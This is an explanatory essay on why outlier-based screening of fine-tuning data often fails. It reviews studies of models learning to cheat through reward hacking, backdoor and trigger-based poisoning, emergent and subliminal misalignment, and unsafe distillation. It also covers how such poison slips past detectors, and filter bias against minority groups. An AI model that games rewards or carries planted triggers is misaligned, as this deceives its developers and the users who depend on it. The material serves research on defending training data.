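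Cheating does not always spread. Of eight models that went straight to reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat, and Llama 3.1 8B's cheating rate stayed near zero even after fine-tuning on the contaminated data. Results from other experiments differ on how easily models learn to cheat. In *Steering RL Training*, a Qwen model learned to cheat within about 80 to 100 steps in every observed run, and cheated 79% of the time in the evaluation environment. But in *Investigating reward hacking*, the research group EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit and reported that Qwen models learned to cheat very slowly unless explicitly asked to look for exploits. A developer can't assume that cheating will stay rare or that it will take over, and would have to measure it during training.

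### Dense in one place, rare overall

Harmful examples can be rare in the whole dataset and still be the majority in one part of it. Suppose 90 of the 100 flattering conversations in the running example concern high-risk investments, and the dataset has 20 other conversations on that subject. Flattering conversations then make up 1% of the dataset but 82% of the conversations about high-risk investments.

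Many outlier scores compare each example only with its own group. If the developer computes a separate average for each subject, the average investment conversation is flattering, and the 20 candid ones lie farthest from it. Scores based on nearest neighbors have the same problem if the flattering conversations share a template and the candid ones all differ. The majority reversal happens inside the group even though premise 1 is true of the dataset as a whole. The Chatbot Arena votes on invalid moral claims are a measured case, since the gap there was almost three times the overall gap.

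One response is to treat density as the warning sign. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*, noticed that poisoned answers tend to resemble one another, because an attacker wants the same output each time, while clean answers are as varied as the questions. Their detector works in three steps:

1. A small, separate model answers each request. If any sentence of the training answer shares too few word pairs with that model's answer, the example is suspicious.
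2. The program represents each suspicious answer by how often it uses each word, giving more weight to words that few answers contain, and sorts the answers into up to ten clusters.
3. It keeps the cluster whose members are the most spread out and discards all the others as poisoned.

The last step is the reverse of a density screen. In two sets of Chinese-English translations, the detector caught 96.2% to 99.8% of the poisoned examples, with a false-positive rate that rounded to zero. Before screening, the planted output appeared in 80% to 92% of answers to prompts with the trigger, and after screening it appeared in none.

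The first step matters because clustering struggles when poison is scarce. Chen and colleagues tested clustering with and without it on 10,000 translations. These are the results when the trigger was a rare word:

| Poisoned share | Clustering alone: recall | False-positive rate | With the first step: recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.7% | 23.2% | 65.4% | 0.0% |
| 2% | 65.9% | 0.0% | 97.8% | 0.0% |
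| 5% | 97.8% | 0.0% | 97.4% | 0.0% |

When 1% of the examples were poisoned, clustering alone discarded about 2,300 clean examples to remove 100 poisoned ones, a precision of about 4%. The first step marks all the poisoned examples and about 15% of the clean ones as suspicious, which raises the poisoned share of the examples to be clustered from 1% to about 6%. Here a larger share of harmful data makes detection easier, the opposite of what we would expect from premise 1.

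This detector relies on clean answers not forming compact clusters, but harmless data can be repetitive too. Customer-service replies or standard refusals might well form tight clusters, which the third step would discard. Because the program keeps only the loosest cluster, it can also discard examples from datasets with no poison. On such datasets, it removed 0.04% and 4.74% of the translations and 9.42% of a set of question-and-answer examples. It could also miss some poison. The planted answers all contained the same short sentence, such as an order to get out of the way, and an attacker who varied the wording would be harder to catch. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that the first step is hard to apply to open-ended requests, where two good answers may share few words.

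### Whether a smaller share does less harm

Even where premise 1 holds, a small share of harmful examples is reassuring only if it does little damage. A smaller share often does less. Before reinforcement learning, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on sets of 2,000 puzzle attempts, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. Cheating always took off later at 5% than at the larger shares. In two of the models it also leveled off lower, at about 19% and 40%, compared with 45% to 52% for the larger shares. The third model ended up cheating about 80% of the time whatever the share.

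When Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful chat, average misalignment rose with the share of insecure code. But on some test questions, misalignment peaked at an intermediate share and then fell, and on some others it appeared suddenly past a threshold.

*Homeopathic Learning*, by Matt Clarke and colleagues, gives the clearest exception. They instructed a model to respond only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael, which produced poisoned examples that contained no German. The clean examples were lists that the same model wrote for other users without the instruction. They then fine-tuned the original model, Qwen3-8B, on 30,000 lists and varied the share that were poisoned. When no lists were poisoned, the model never answered in German. When 30% were poisoned, it answered in German 58.7% of the time if a prompt mentioned Michael.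 When all of them were poisoned, that rate was zero.

Adding clean data to a fixed amount of poison had a similar effect. With 5,000 poisoned lists, the rate rose from 0% to 72.0% as the number of clean lists went from zero to 100,000, even though the poisoned share fell from 100% to under 5%. The extra training steps don't explain the rise, because training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still produced no German.

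The effect also appeared when no model had written the poisoned answers. Clarke and colleagues took bird names from an 1838 book that are no longer in use and used them as answers to requests from Michael. After training on 600 of these examples, Qwen3-8B wrote like someone from the 19th century in 8.1% of its answers to prompts with the name Michael. Adding 20,000 examples in which James or Alice requested bird names and the answers were names still in use raised the figure to 71.9%.

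A third experiment used examples of reward hacking, each with an instruction saying that only passing the grading script mattered. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers under that instruction 6.7% of the time, compared with 4.3% before training. When four fifths of the training examples were clean, the rate was 15.7%. Under an ordinary instruction it stayed at 4.5%, so a test without the grading-script instruction would not have shown the change.

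Clarke and colleagues explain these results with a small regression model. Every poisoned example has two features that could account for the trait: the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (Michael). Let u be how much of the trait the model attributes to the task, and v how much it attributes to the trigger. With n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples of the same task, training chooses u and v to minimize

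n_p(1 − u − v)² + n_c u² + a u² + c v²

The first term is the error on poisoned examples, where u and v should add up to 1. The second is the error on clean examples, which have the task but not the trait. The last two penalize moving away from the original model. Clarke and colleagues assume that a is much smaller than c. They assume this because the task is a large part of each example and the trigger is a single name, so a small adjustment to the task is enough to fit the data.

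An ordinary question that mentions Michael has the trigger but not the task, so the trait appears there with strength v. Solving for v gives

v = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c))

where q runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. Clarke and colleagues illustrate the formula with a = 50 and c = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, v is 0.03, because it is cheaper to blame the task. With 100,000 closely matching clean examples (q = 1), blaming the task would cause errors on all of them, and v rises to 0.76.

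The formula fits several other findings. It requires a trigger, and when Clarke and colleagues deleted the names from every example, German answers disappeared in all nine versions of the experiment they tried. It also requires clean data that resembles the poison. Replacing all the clean lists with general instructions reduced the German rate to zero. In the reward-hacking experiment, replacing the clean examples with math word problems lowered the misalignment rate from 15.7% to 6.0%.

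The formula fits less well elsewhere. For a fixed total and q = 1, v is highest when about half the data is poisoned, but the measured peak was at 30%. A lower q would move the peak toward 30%, but nobody measured q. The formula also keeps v below about 0.03 when there is no clean data, however much poison there is. Yet one run of a different model, Gemma-3-4b-it, answered in German 74% of the time after training on 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean data. Clarke and colleagues treat the regression as a simplified hypothesis. Apart from a small image classifier, their experiments used two small language models and poison that they made themselves, so it is unclear how often this happens in real fine-tuning data.

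Still, the results are a problem for anyone who judges examples in isolation. A developer suspicious of the 5,000 lists might fine-tune a model on them alone, find that it behaves normally, and approve them. A model then trained on those lists mixed with lists from other users would learn the behavior. An outlier score does compare each example with the others, but it only measures how far the example stands out, and the poisoned lists are harmful because they closely resemble the clean ones.

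Replacing bad data can also backfire. A developer who replaced 70% of an entirely poisoned set of 30,000 lists with clean ones would raise the German rate from zero to 58.7%. In the formula, however, deleting poisoned examples always lowers v if the clean data stays the same.

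## When harmful examples resemble ordinary ones

Premise 2 is that harmful examples lie where examples are sparse. If a representation places harmful examples among harmless ones, a rarity screen will miss them, and any other screen that uses that representation will also be limited in how well it can do.

### The limit on any detector

The limit is the total variation distance between the harmful and harmless examples. To compute it, divide the representation into regions, find the share of each group that falls in each region, and add up the differences wherever the harmful share is larger. The distance is 0 if the two groups have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. Here is the calculation for the concentrated case, in which most of the 100 flattering conversations are about money:

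| Region | Share of flattering | Share of harmless | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money and careers | 90% | 49.6% | +40.4 |
| Coding help | 9% | 30.2% | −21.2 |
| Recipes | 1% | 15.1% | −14.1 |
| Rare diseases and Faroese grammar | 0% | 5.1% | −5.1 |

Only the first region has a positive difference, so the distance is 0.404.

A screen flags some of the regions. Its recall is the share of flattering conversations in them, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless ones. Recall minus the false-positive rate is therefore the sum of the differences over the flagged regions. That sum is largest when the screen flags every region with a positive difference and no others, so

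recall − false-positive rate ≤ total variation distance

Flagging examples about money and careers achieves the highest score any screen can reach on this measure. It catches 90% of the harmful examples but also deletes 49.6% of the harmless ones. Flagging the sparsest region scores −5.1 points, which is worse than flagging at random.

When the distance D is 0.1, a screen that catches 90% of the harmful examples must also flag at least 80% of the harmless ones. AUROC is at most 1 − (1 − D)²/2, which is about 0.6 here. A screen could still have high precision with low recall, since a tenth of the harmful examples might lie in a region with no harmless ones.

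Further processing of the representation can't raise the limit. For example, if a program merges the first two regions, the merged region contains 99% of the flattering conversations and 79.8% of the harmless ones, so the distance falls to 0.192. Any rule that uses the processed numbers is also a rule about the original numbers, with the processing as its first step, so the original limit already applies to it.

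Processing can still help in practice, because the limit assumes the developer knows which regions to flag, and a good transformation can make those regions easier to find. Raising the limit itself requires going back to the text and recording something the first representation left out, such as whether the reply praises the user's plan.

### Typical alone, unusual as a group

Outlier scores can be almost useless even when the limit is high. In the earlier bell-shaped cloud, with 10,000 dimensions and a standard deviation of 1 in each, a typical harmless example lies about 100 units from the center. Suppose the harmful examples form an identical cloud, shifted 3 units along one direction.

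The shift adds 3² = 9 to the average squared distance from the harmless center, raising it from 10,000 to 10,009. A harmful example therefore typically lies √10,009 ≈ 100.05 units away, compared with 100 for a harmless one. Distances within each group vary by about 0.7, so a difference of 0.05 is too small to identify a harmful example by its distance.

| Score | Gap between groups | Standard deviation | Highest possible recall minus false-positive rate |
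|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the center | 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.03 |
| Position along the shifted direction | 3 | 1 | 0.87 |

A cutoff halfway along the shifted direction catches 93.3% of the harmful examples and flags 6.7% of the harmless ones. Measuring only the distance from the center discards nearly all of the information that separates the two groups.

Nearest-neighbor scores do no better. Two harmless examples are typically about 141.4 units apart. The distance between a harmful example and a harmless one is typically only about 0.03 units greater, which is small compared with the variation of about 1 unit in such distances. Two harmful examples are as far apart as two harmless ones, so the harmful group does not look like a cluster.

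The harmful group does look unusual. Averaging 100 harmless examples cancels most of their random variation, leaving the average about 10 units from the center. The average of 100 harmful examples is about 10.44 units away. The standard deviation of this distance is only about 0.07, so the harmful group is six standard deviations farther out than expected, though each member looks typical. However, this test requires knowing which 100 examples to average.

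Even with that knowledge, the developer needs many examples to find the direction, because random variation in thousands of other directions obscures the shift. Along a line from the center to the average of 100 known harmful examples, the two groups are only 0.9 standard deviations apart. The separation grows to 2.1 standard deviations with 1,000 examples and 2.8 with 10,000.

A developer without labels could look for the direction of greatest variance, as spectral signatures do. If 1% of the examples are harmful, the variance along the shifted direction is 1.09 instead of 1. But in a sample of 10,000 examples with 10,000 dimensions, chance produces directions with a variance of almost 4. A standard result on random matrices implies that the direction of greatest variance begins to point toward the shift only when the dataset exceeds about 1.3 million examples. If 10% are harmful, about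 15,000 examples are enough. Real representations often vary mainly along a few directions, so these figures illustrate how the difficulty grows but don't predict how many conversations a developer would need.

### Planted patterns and natural ones

Finding an unusual direction would not show that it is harmful. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that some natural patterns work just like planted triggers. In ImageNet, tennis balls are so closely tied to one label that adding a ball to another picture can make a classifier label it "tennis ball". Deer antlers have a similar effect in CIFAR-10. Nobody planted either pattern, but an attacker could have produced the same data, so a detector that uses only the data cannot distinguish the two cases.

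Existing defenses get around this with assumptions, which Khaddaj and colleagues sort into four kinds:

- Poisoned and clean examples separate in the model's representation.
- The trigger has a particular form, such as a small size.
- Poisoned examples don't improve accuracy on clean ones.
- Common natural features are enough to classify well.

An attacker can violate any of the first three. The last seems unrealistic, because many features that matter for accuracy appear in only a few examples.

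Their own assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature, depends on a definition of strength. Let g(k) be the model's average score on examples with some feature when its training set contains k examples with that feature. The feature's strength is then

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A rare dog breed is a strong feature because each extra photograph helps the model recognize the breed, while grass is a weak feature. The assumption is that the trigger is stronger, by some margin, than every other feature that appears in the same number of examples.

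The argument for this assumption is that the trigger has no effect on the model before a successful attack and controls its behavior afterward, so g must rise steeply somewhere. If another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to flag the weaker one first. But the steep rise could occur at a different k from the one where the defender measures strength.

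This happened in one of eight attacks that Khaddaj and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10. They estimated strength by training 100,000 networks per attack, typically on random halves of the data, and used the true labels to check the assumption. The trigger's estimated strength separated poisoned from clean images with an AUROC of at least 0.97 in seven attacks, but only 0.609 in the eighth. In that attack, half the dataset still contained so many poisoned images that adding more made no difference. Using random subsets of 30% raised the AUROC to 0.993.

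The actual screen used no labels and reached AUROCs between 0.744 and 0.955. Removing the highest-scoring tenth of the images (a fifth in one case) raised accuracy on images with the trigger from as low as 11% to between 83% and 85%. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

The assumption fits backdoors better than other misaligned data. If a model already tends to flatter, one more flattering conversation may barely change it, so flattery could be a weak feature. A useful but unusual subject, like the rare dog breed, could be a strong feature, and the screen would then flag it.

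Text filters have also struggled. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* tested filters on 5,140 examples, 100 of them poisoned, and the best had an F1 score of only 0.378. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, and a perfect filter scores 1. The best filter was an anomaly detector applied to the replies alone, with a precision of 36.9% and a recall of 38.8%. The same detector found no poisoned examples when applied to the requests alone. A language model that judged each example for quality and safety had a precision of 1.7%, no better than picking at random.

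The best result implies a total variation distance of at least about 0.37 in that detector's representation. The failures elsewhere don't imply that the distance was near zero, because a better detector might have succeeded. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) likewise report in *Phantom Transfer* that embedding-based outlier filters failed to stop a data-poisoning attack.

### Harm that needs no disguise

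Harmful examples can look ordinary even when nobody tries to hide them. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. Each question had a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. The obvious errors were often cartoonish, such as telling people never to see a doctor. The subtle ones contained more technical detail.

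They fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set of answers and tested it on 44 prompts that might draw out malicious or unethical replies. All the wrong-answer sets caused broad misalignment, while the correct ones did not. On average, the subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than the obvious ones.

The grading may explain part of this difference, because it counted absurd or satirical answers as incoherent rather than misaligned, and models trained on obvious errors gave more of them. Still, the experiment gives no reason to think subtle errors are safer. Wang and colleagues didn't compute outlier scores, but a screen that removed only the obvious errors would leave the subtle ones, which did at least as much damage.

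Some harmful examples contain no errors. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, fine-tuned four models on about 1,000 answers from settings such as animal breeding, where selecting by sex is normal. They then asked the models about fairness between men and women. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%. Similarly, training on appropriate advice to keep or share data, such as research data, led to bad advice about users' private data.

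A language model had already removed the training answers it flagged as misaligned, generally less than 1%. Scores on three general alignment tests also changed little after training, so a developer could check both the data and the model without noticing the problem. Adding good answers about users' private data to the privacy data helped, but adding general safety examples did not reliably help, even when they outnumbered the original examples four to one.

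Bakman and colleagues found that the original models already represented the two kinds of question similarly, which partly explains why training on one also changed how the model treated the other. They deliberately wrote the test questions to resemble the training questions, which probably made the effect larger, but a smaller effect remained when they reworded the privacy questions. They also report the effect in Dolly, an existing fine-tuning dataset.

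### Traits that pass through unrelated text

In subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered, one model picks up a trait by training on unrelated text written by another model that has the trait. In their best-known experiment, a "teacher" model that preferred owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The researchers found that misalignment could spread in the same way.

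Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the effect with other traits. A student trained on 10,000 number sequences from a teacher that favored Donald Trump named Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for a student trained on an ordinary teacher's sequences. Yet a simple classifier they trained to tell whether a sequence came from a teacher with a trait or an ordinary one had an AUROC of only 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

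*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) helps explain how a dataset can teach something that no single example shows. The researchers counted how often each number came first in a teacher model's sequences, then replaced every number with a random draw from those frequencies. This destroyed any pattern within a sequence, but 40% to 92% of the transfer remained across four traits and three small models.

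Suppose a trait raises the frequency of one opening number from 1.0% to 1.2%. A single sequence that starts with this number is almost no evidence of the trait. Over 10,000 sequences, however, the number comes first about 120 times instead of 100, while chance typically shifts that count by about 10. Training can combine many such small differences.

Methods that examine a whole dataset can detect what screening examples one at a time misses. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) tests one such method, SALVE, which recovers prompts that describe what a dataset teaches. The researchers mixed number sequences from teacher models that preferred a particular animal with unrelated sequences, in varying proportions. The recovered prompts began to name the animal at the same proportions at which a student model trained on the mixture began to prefer it. A developer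 could use these prompts as a warning to reject a data source, but they don't identify which examples to delete.

In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tried to identify influential sequences with attribution scores, which estimate how much each training example contributes to a chosen behavior. They ranked the sequences and trained separate student models on the highest- and lowest-ranked tenths. In one Qwen model, the ranking often separated influential sequences from the rest, and the top 30% were enough to teach the full preference for dogs. In a Llama model the ranking worked weakly, and in an OLMo model it hardly worked except for the dog preference.

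Scoring individual tokens worked better than scoring whole sequences. Weckbecker and colleagues suggest that the signal lies in a few tokens scattered across many sequences, so averaging over a whole sequence hides some of it. Averaging is a problem even for a score designed to measure influence rather than rarity. Deleting whole examples would remove many harmless tokens along with the few that carry the signal.

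Subliminal learning depends on the models and the training method. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in a Ministral model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) traced the effect to LoRA, a common shortcut that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original model unchanged. Training all the model's parameters made the effect disappear.

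The prompt mattered too. After one such fine-tuning run, a Qwen model named wolves in 50.4% of answers when the test used the same opening instructions as the training. Without those instructions, the figure was 12.9%, close to the 8.9% before training. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unreliable way to transmit behavior. But developers can't rely on this unreliability for safety, because many of them use the shortcut and often keep the same instructions.

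More complex behavior can also spread this way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), students trained on number sequences from a teacher that cheated at a chess game tried to cheat in 58.3% of games. But they were also trained on the probabilities the teacher gave to its 32 most likely next tokens at every step, which a text-only screen would not check.

### Removing the visible harm

Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher model's outputs or probabilities, and developers often use it to make smaller or cheaper models. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) tested whether removing visibly bad outputs makes distillation safe. Narrow fine-tuning had made their teachers broadly misaligned, and each student started from the same original model as its teacher.

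In one test, a Llama student trained only on the text of the teacher's answers to harmless prompts, keeping only answers that a language model scored above 60 out of 100 for both alignment and coherence. The student still gave misaligned answers to 57.6% of the test prompts, compared with 6.7% for the original model and 83.3% for the teachers. Some mildly bad answers may have passed the filter, but the remaining text was much less harmful than the behavior the student learned from it. When the teachers answered math problems instead, the student's rate was 25.6%, even though there were over six times as many answers.

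In another test, the student wrote its own answers and the teacher supplied only the probability of each token the student had chosen. Training moved the student toward the teacher's probabilities. To test whether this simply reinforced the student's occasional bad answers, Askin and colleagues excluded the answers that failed the same filter, about 15% to 20% of the total, from training.

| Student | Misaligned answers with filtering | Without filtering |
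|---|---|---|
| Llama | 39.6% | 39.3% |
| Qwen | 37.6% | 36.8% |
| OLMo | 33.8% | 34.4% |

Filtering made almost no difference. This is weaker evidence against data screening than it may seem, because the harmful influence came from the teacher's probabilities, not the text being filtered. Askin and colleagues confirmed this by retraining a misaligned Llama student on the same unsafe answers that had misaligned it, but with probabilities from a well-behaved teacher. The share of misaligned answers fell from 75.3% to 3.3%.

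## When harmless minority content is flagged

Premise 3, that rare examples are mostly harmful, can fail even when the screen's estimates are accurate. In swamping, the screen flags good data because harmful examples have distorted its estimate of what is normal. But a harmless question about Faroese grammar can be flagged without any such distortion, because it really is rare.

### Few harmful examples, many false alarms

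Suppose a screen flags 90% of harmful conversations and 5% of harmless ones. Its precision then depends on how many of the 10,000 conversations are harmful:

| Harmful conversations | Harmful and flagged | Harmless and flagged | Total flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 1,350 | 67% |
| 100 | 90 | 495 | 585 | 15% |
| 10 | 9 | 500 | 509 | 2% |

The screen's AUROC could be the same in every row, but its precision falls with the number of harmful conversations. If a share ε of the data is harmful,

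precision = recall × ε / [recall × ε + false-positive rate × (1 − ε)]

The screen would need a false-positive rate of about 0.9% to reach 50% precision at the same recall if there were 100 harmful conversations, and about 0.09% if there were ten.

Low precision means more reading if a person reviews everything flagged. The reviewer reads 6.5 conversations for each harmful one when the data contains 100 harmful conversations, and about 57 when it contains ten. If the developer instead deletes everything the screen flags, they lose about 5% of the harmless data, which may be tolerable when the losses are spread evenly.

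They may not be. Suppose 300 of the harmless conversations are in a minority dialect, and the screen flags 60% of them:

| Harmless conversations | Before screening | Flagged | False-positive rate | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority dialect | 300 | 180 | 60% | 120 |
| All others | 9,600 | 315 | 3.3% | 9,285 |
| Total | 9,900 | 495 | 5% | 9,405 |

The overall false-positive rate is still 5%, so a developer who checks only that number will see nothing wrong, but the dialect's share of the harmless data has fallen from 3% to 1.3%. The developer would discover the problem by reading a random 100 of the 585 flagged conversations, since about 31 of the 100 would be in the dialect.

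### Why so much data is rare

Rare harmless examples tend to be numerous, which makes premise 3 harder to defend. Natural data tends to have a long tail, in which many kinds of example are each rare but together make up a large share of the total. For example, photographs of birds include many species, seen from many angles and half hidden by different leaves.

A Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/i, is a standard model of this. With 50,000 kinds and 50,000 examples, the most common kind appears about 4,400 times. Every kind ranked below about 4,400 has an expected count of less than one, but together those kinds make up about 21% of the data.

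Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, used this distribution to calculate how much accuracy a model loses by ignoring examples that are the only one of their kind. These examples make up about 17% of the sample. An algorithm that does not learn them will have an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than the best possible algorithm, whose error rate is about 15% in a task with ten equally common answers. Deleting these examples would have the same effect, since a model can't learn an example it never sees.

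The loss is large because some of these examples belong to kinds that will come up again. If a kind makes up about 1 in 50,000 cases, learning its single example improves accuracy on all future cases of that kind, but if it is far rarer, learning the example achieves almost nothing. Feldman's main point is that an algorithm can't distinguish these two situations from one example. To learn the useful examples, it has to learn the useless ones too, including some with wrong labels.

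The argument assumes that the model can't work out the right answer for a rare kind from the other kinds. Language models often can. For example, training on Icelandic may help a model with Faroese. The theory is also about classification. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) warns that memorizing can hurt when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how far such results extend to typical datasets.

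Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on photographs. They measured how much a network memorizes an example by the difference that including it makes to the network's accuracy on that same example:

memorization = P(correct when trained with it) − P(correct when trained without it)

For *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 networks on random 70% subsets of ImageNet, because retraining without each image in turn would have taken millions of runs. They then compared the networks that had seen a given image with those that had not. About 32% of the images had a memorization score of at least 0.3, meaning that training on the image raised the chance of classifying it correctly by at least 30 percentage points. Removing these images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6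 for a random set of the same size.

That difference is modest, but the highly memorized images included bad examples, such as mislabeled photographs, as well as unusual ones, so one might have expected removing them to do less damage than removing random images. Feldman and Zhang also found 1,462 test images, 2.9% of the test set, whose accuracy depended noticeably on particular memorized training images. For 1,298 of them, it depended on just one, which usually looked like the test image. A screen that deleted that training image would make the network worse at recognizing the similar test image, with little effect on overall accuracy.

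### Whose text filters remove

Several audits have measured how unevenly filters affect different groups, and they show that gaps like the one in the dialect example occur in practice. Most of the audited filters use word lists or classifiers instead of outlier scores, so the audits do not directly test a rarity screen.

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, studied C4, a collection of web pages used to train large language models. Its creators had deleted every document containing any word from a list of "bad" words, which reduced the collection from 395 million documents to 365 million. Dodge and colleagues sorted a sample of 100,000 deleted documents into 50 groups by topic. Largely sexual groups contained only 31% of the sample, and some others concerned science, medicine, law and politics.

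They also ran a program that estimates which variety of English a document is in. The word list had removed 42% of the documents classed as African American English and 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those classed as White-aligned English.

These figures are less certain than they look. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used the same program on C4 and asked three native speakers of African American English to check a sample of its results. The speakers found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the documents, even among those the program rated most likely to contain it. Many of the others were lists of search terms or names of musicians. Some of the text the word list removed was therefore not in the dialect.

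Deas and colleagues also tested 16 newer filters for language, toxicity and quality on another web collection. Thirteen gave lower average scores to documents classed as African American English than to those classed as White Mainstream English, so these filters would be more likely to remove the African American English documents. But some of the removals from C4 were justified. The speakers more often judged the text inappropriate or stereotyped in the version of C4 without the word-list filter, although they agreed very little on those two questions.

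A filter for text quality is closer to a rarity screen, because it scores how much a document resembles a reference set. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the quality filter OpenAI used for GPT-3, an early large language model. The filter is a classifier trained to distinguish books, Wikipedia and popular web articles from random web pages. They applied it to 910,000 articles from US high school newspapers and compared the average scores of 968 schools.

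Schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban areas scored higher, though each effect was small. The average score rose by 1 percentage point with each doubling of the median home value, and by the same amount with each 17-point increase in the share of adults with college degrees. Other things being equal, schools in entirely rural counties scored about 7 points lower than those in entirely urban ones. All the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

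The filter mostly measured how closely a text's topic and style resembled those of the reference set, so its preferences are hard to defend on grounds of quality. Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference in scores between about 9,900 articles from factually reliable news outlets and 7,700 from unreliable ones. In essays from an English proficiency exam, the question the student was answering predicted the filter's score far better than the examiners' grade did.

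More recent filters have similar problems. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the filtering strategies in them. The strategies reduced harmful content but also left vulnerable groups more underrepresented. A follow-up audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), ran four such filters and three guardrails (classifiers that block unsafe text while a model is in use) on sentences from the web.

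| System | Flagged, cisgender mentions | Flagged, transgender mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual word list | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Llama Guard | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% |

The rates are high partly because the comparison covers only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. By contrast, a list of racist and misogynist slurs flagged a slightly smaller share of transgender mentions (3.5%) than of cisgender ones (5.7%), because it contained no terms for transgender people. Two annotators who read 500 of the sentences would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter had flagged. This figure does not estimate precision in normal use, because Stranisci and colleagues deliberately chose many sentences on which the filters disagreed.

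### How outlier detectors treat small groups

*Outlier Detection Bias Busted* (Ding, Xi and Akoglu, 2024) tested outlier detectors on simulated people, so the true outliers were known. The two groups had 1,000 people each and the same share of true outliers (5% or 10%). Five features differed between the groups, five distinguished the true outliers, and five were irrelevant. The researchers then deleted up to 80% of one group at random and let each detector flag as many people as there were true outliers.

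The isolation forest flagged the smaller group too often because the group's members were now farther apart, so random cuts isolated them sooner. An autoencoder, a network that compresses each example and flags the ones it reconstructs badly, did too. It learns by reducing its total error, and a small group contributes little to that total, so the network doesn't learn to reconstruct the group well.

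Local outlier factor instead flagged the smaller group less. The ordinary members of a thinned-out group are also far apart, so the group's true outliers stood out less from their neighbors, and more of the false alarms fell on the larger group. A developer worried about a minority dialect might prefer this score, but it would also miss harmful examples written in the dialect.

Ding and colleagues also prove similar results for groups of equal size when the members of one are more spread out. An isolation forest could therefore flag text in a dialect without a standard spelling even if the dialect were common. In another test, they gave some members of one group features typical of the other, which broke the group into small fragments. Local outlier factor then flagged so many of the fragments that it eventually flagged nobody from the intact group.

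Ding and colleagues also tested FairOD, an autoencoder with added penalties for treating groups unequally. It handled the difference in group size well but had a higher false-positive rate for the fragmented group. Using it on text would require knowing which group each example belongs to, and Deas and colleagues found that programs that identify dialects make many mistakes. No detector did best in every test. The data were simulated, and Ding and colleagues tuned the settings using the true labels, which a developer would not have. The results therefore indicate which way each score can err, but not by how much in a real dataset.

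### Outliers that look harmless but damage safety

So far, "harmless" has meant that a reader would find nothing wrong with the text. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for premise 3. It found that some unusual examples pass this test and still do serious damage in training.

Self-influence is the squared length of an example's gradient, and it estimates how much training on the example would improve the model's prediction of that same example. In the fine-tuning datasets Dolly and Alpaca, over 90% of the examples with the highest self-influence had extremely short answers. Training on short answers weakened safety, probably because whether a model refuses depends mostly on the first few words of its reply. But it also made the model nearly useless for other purposes. For example,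 a model trained on one-token answers replied only "Cocaine" when asked to recommend an addictive medicine.

Guan and colleagues wanted an attack that would leave the model usable, so they added a term that favors longer answers:

score = log(self-influence + 1) + log(answer length + 1)

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 highest-scoring examples, then gave the model 330 harmful requests. GPT-4 rated the replies from 1 (very safe) to 5 (very harmful).

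| Fine-tuning data | Dolly | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 1.21 | 1.13 |
| The full dataset | 1.61 | 1.38 |
| 100 highest-scoring examples | 3.71 | 3.47 |

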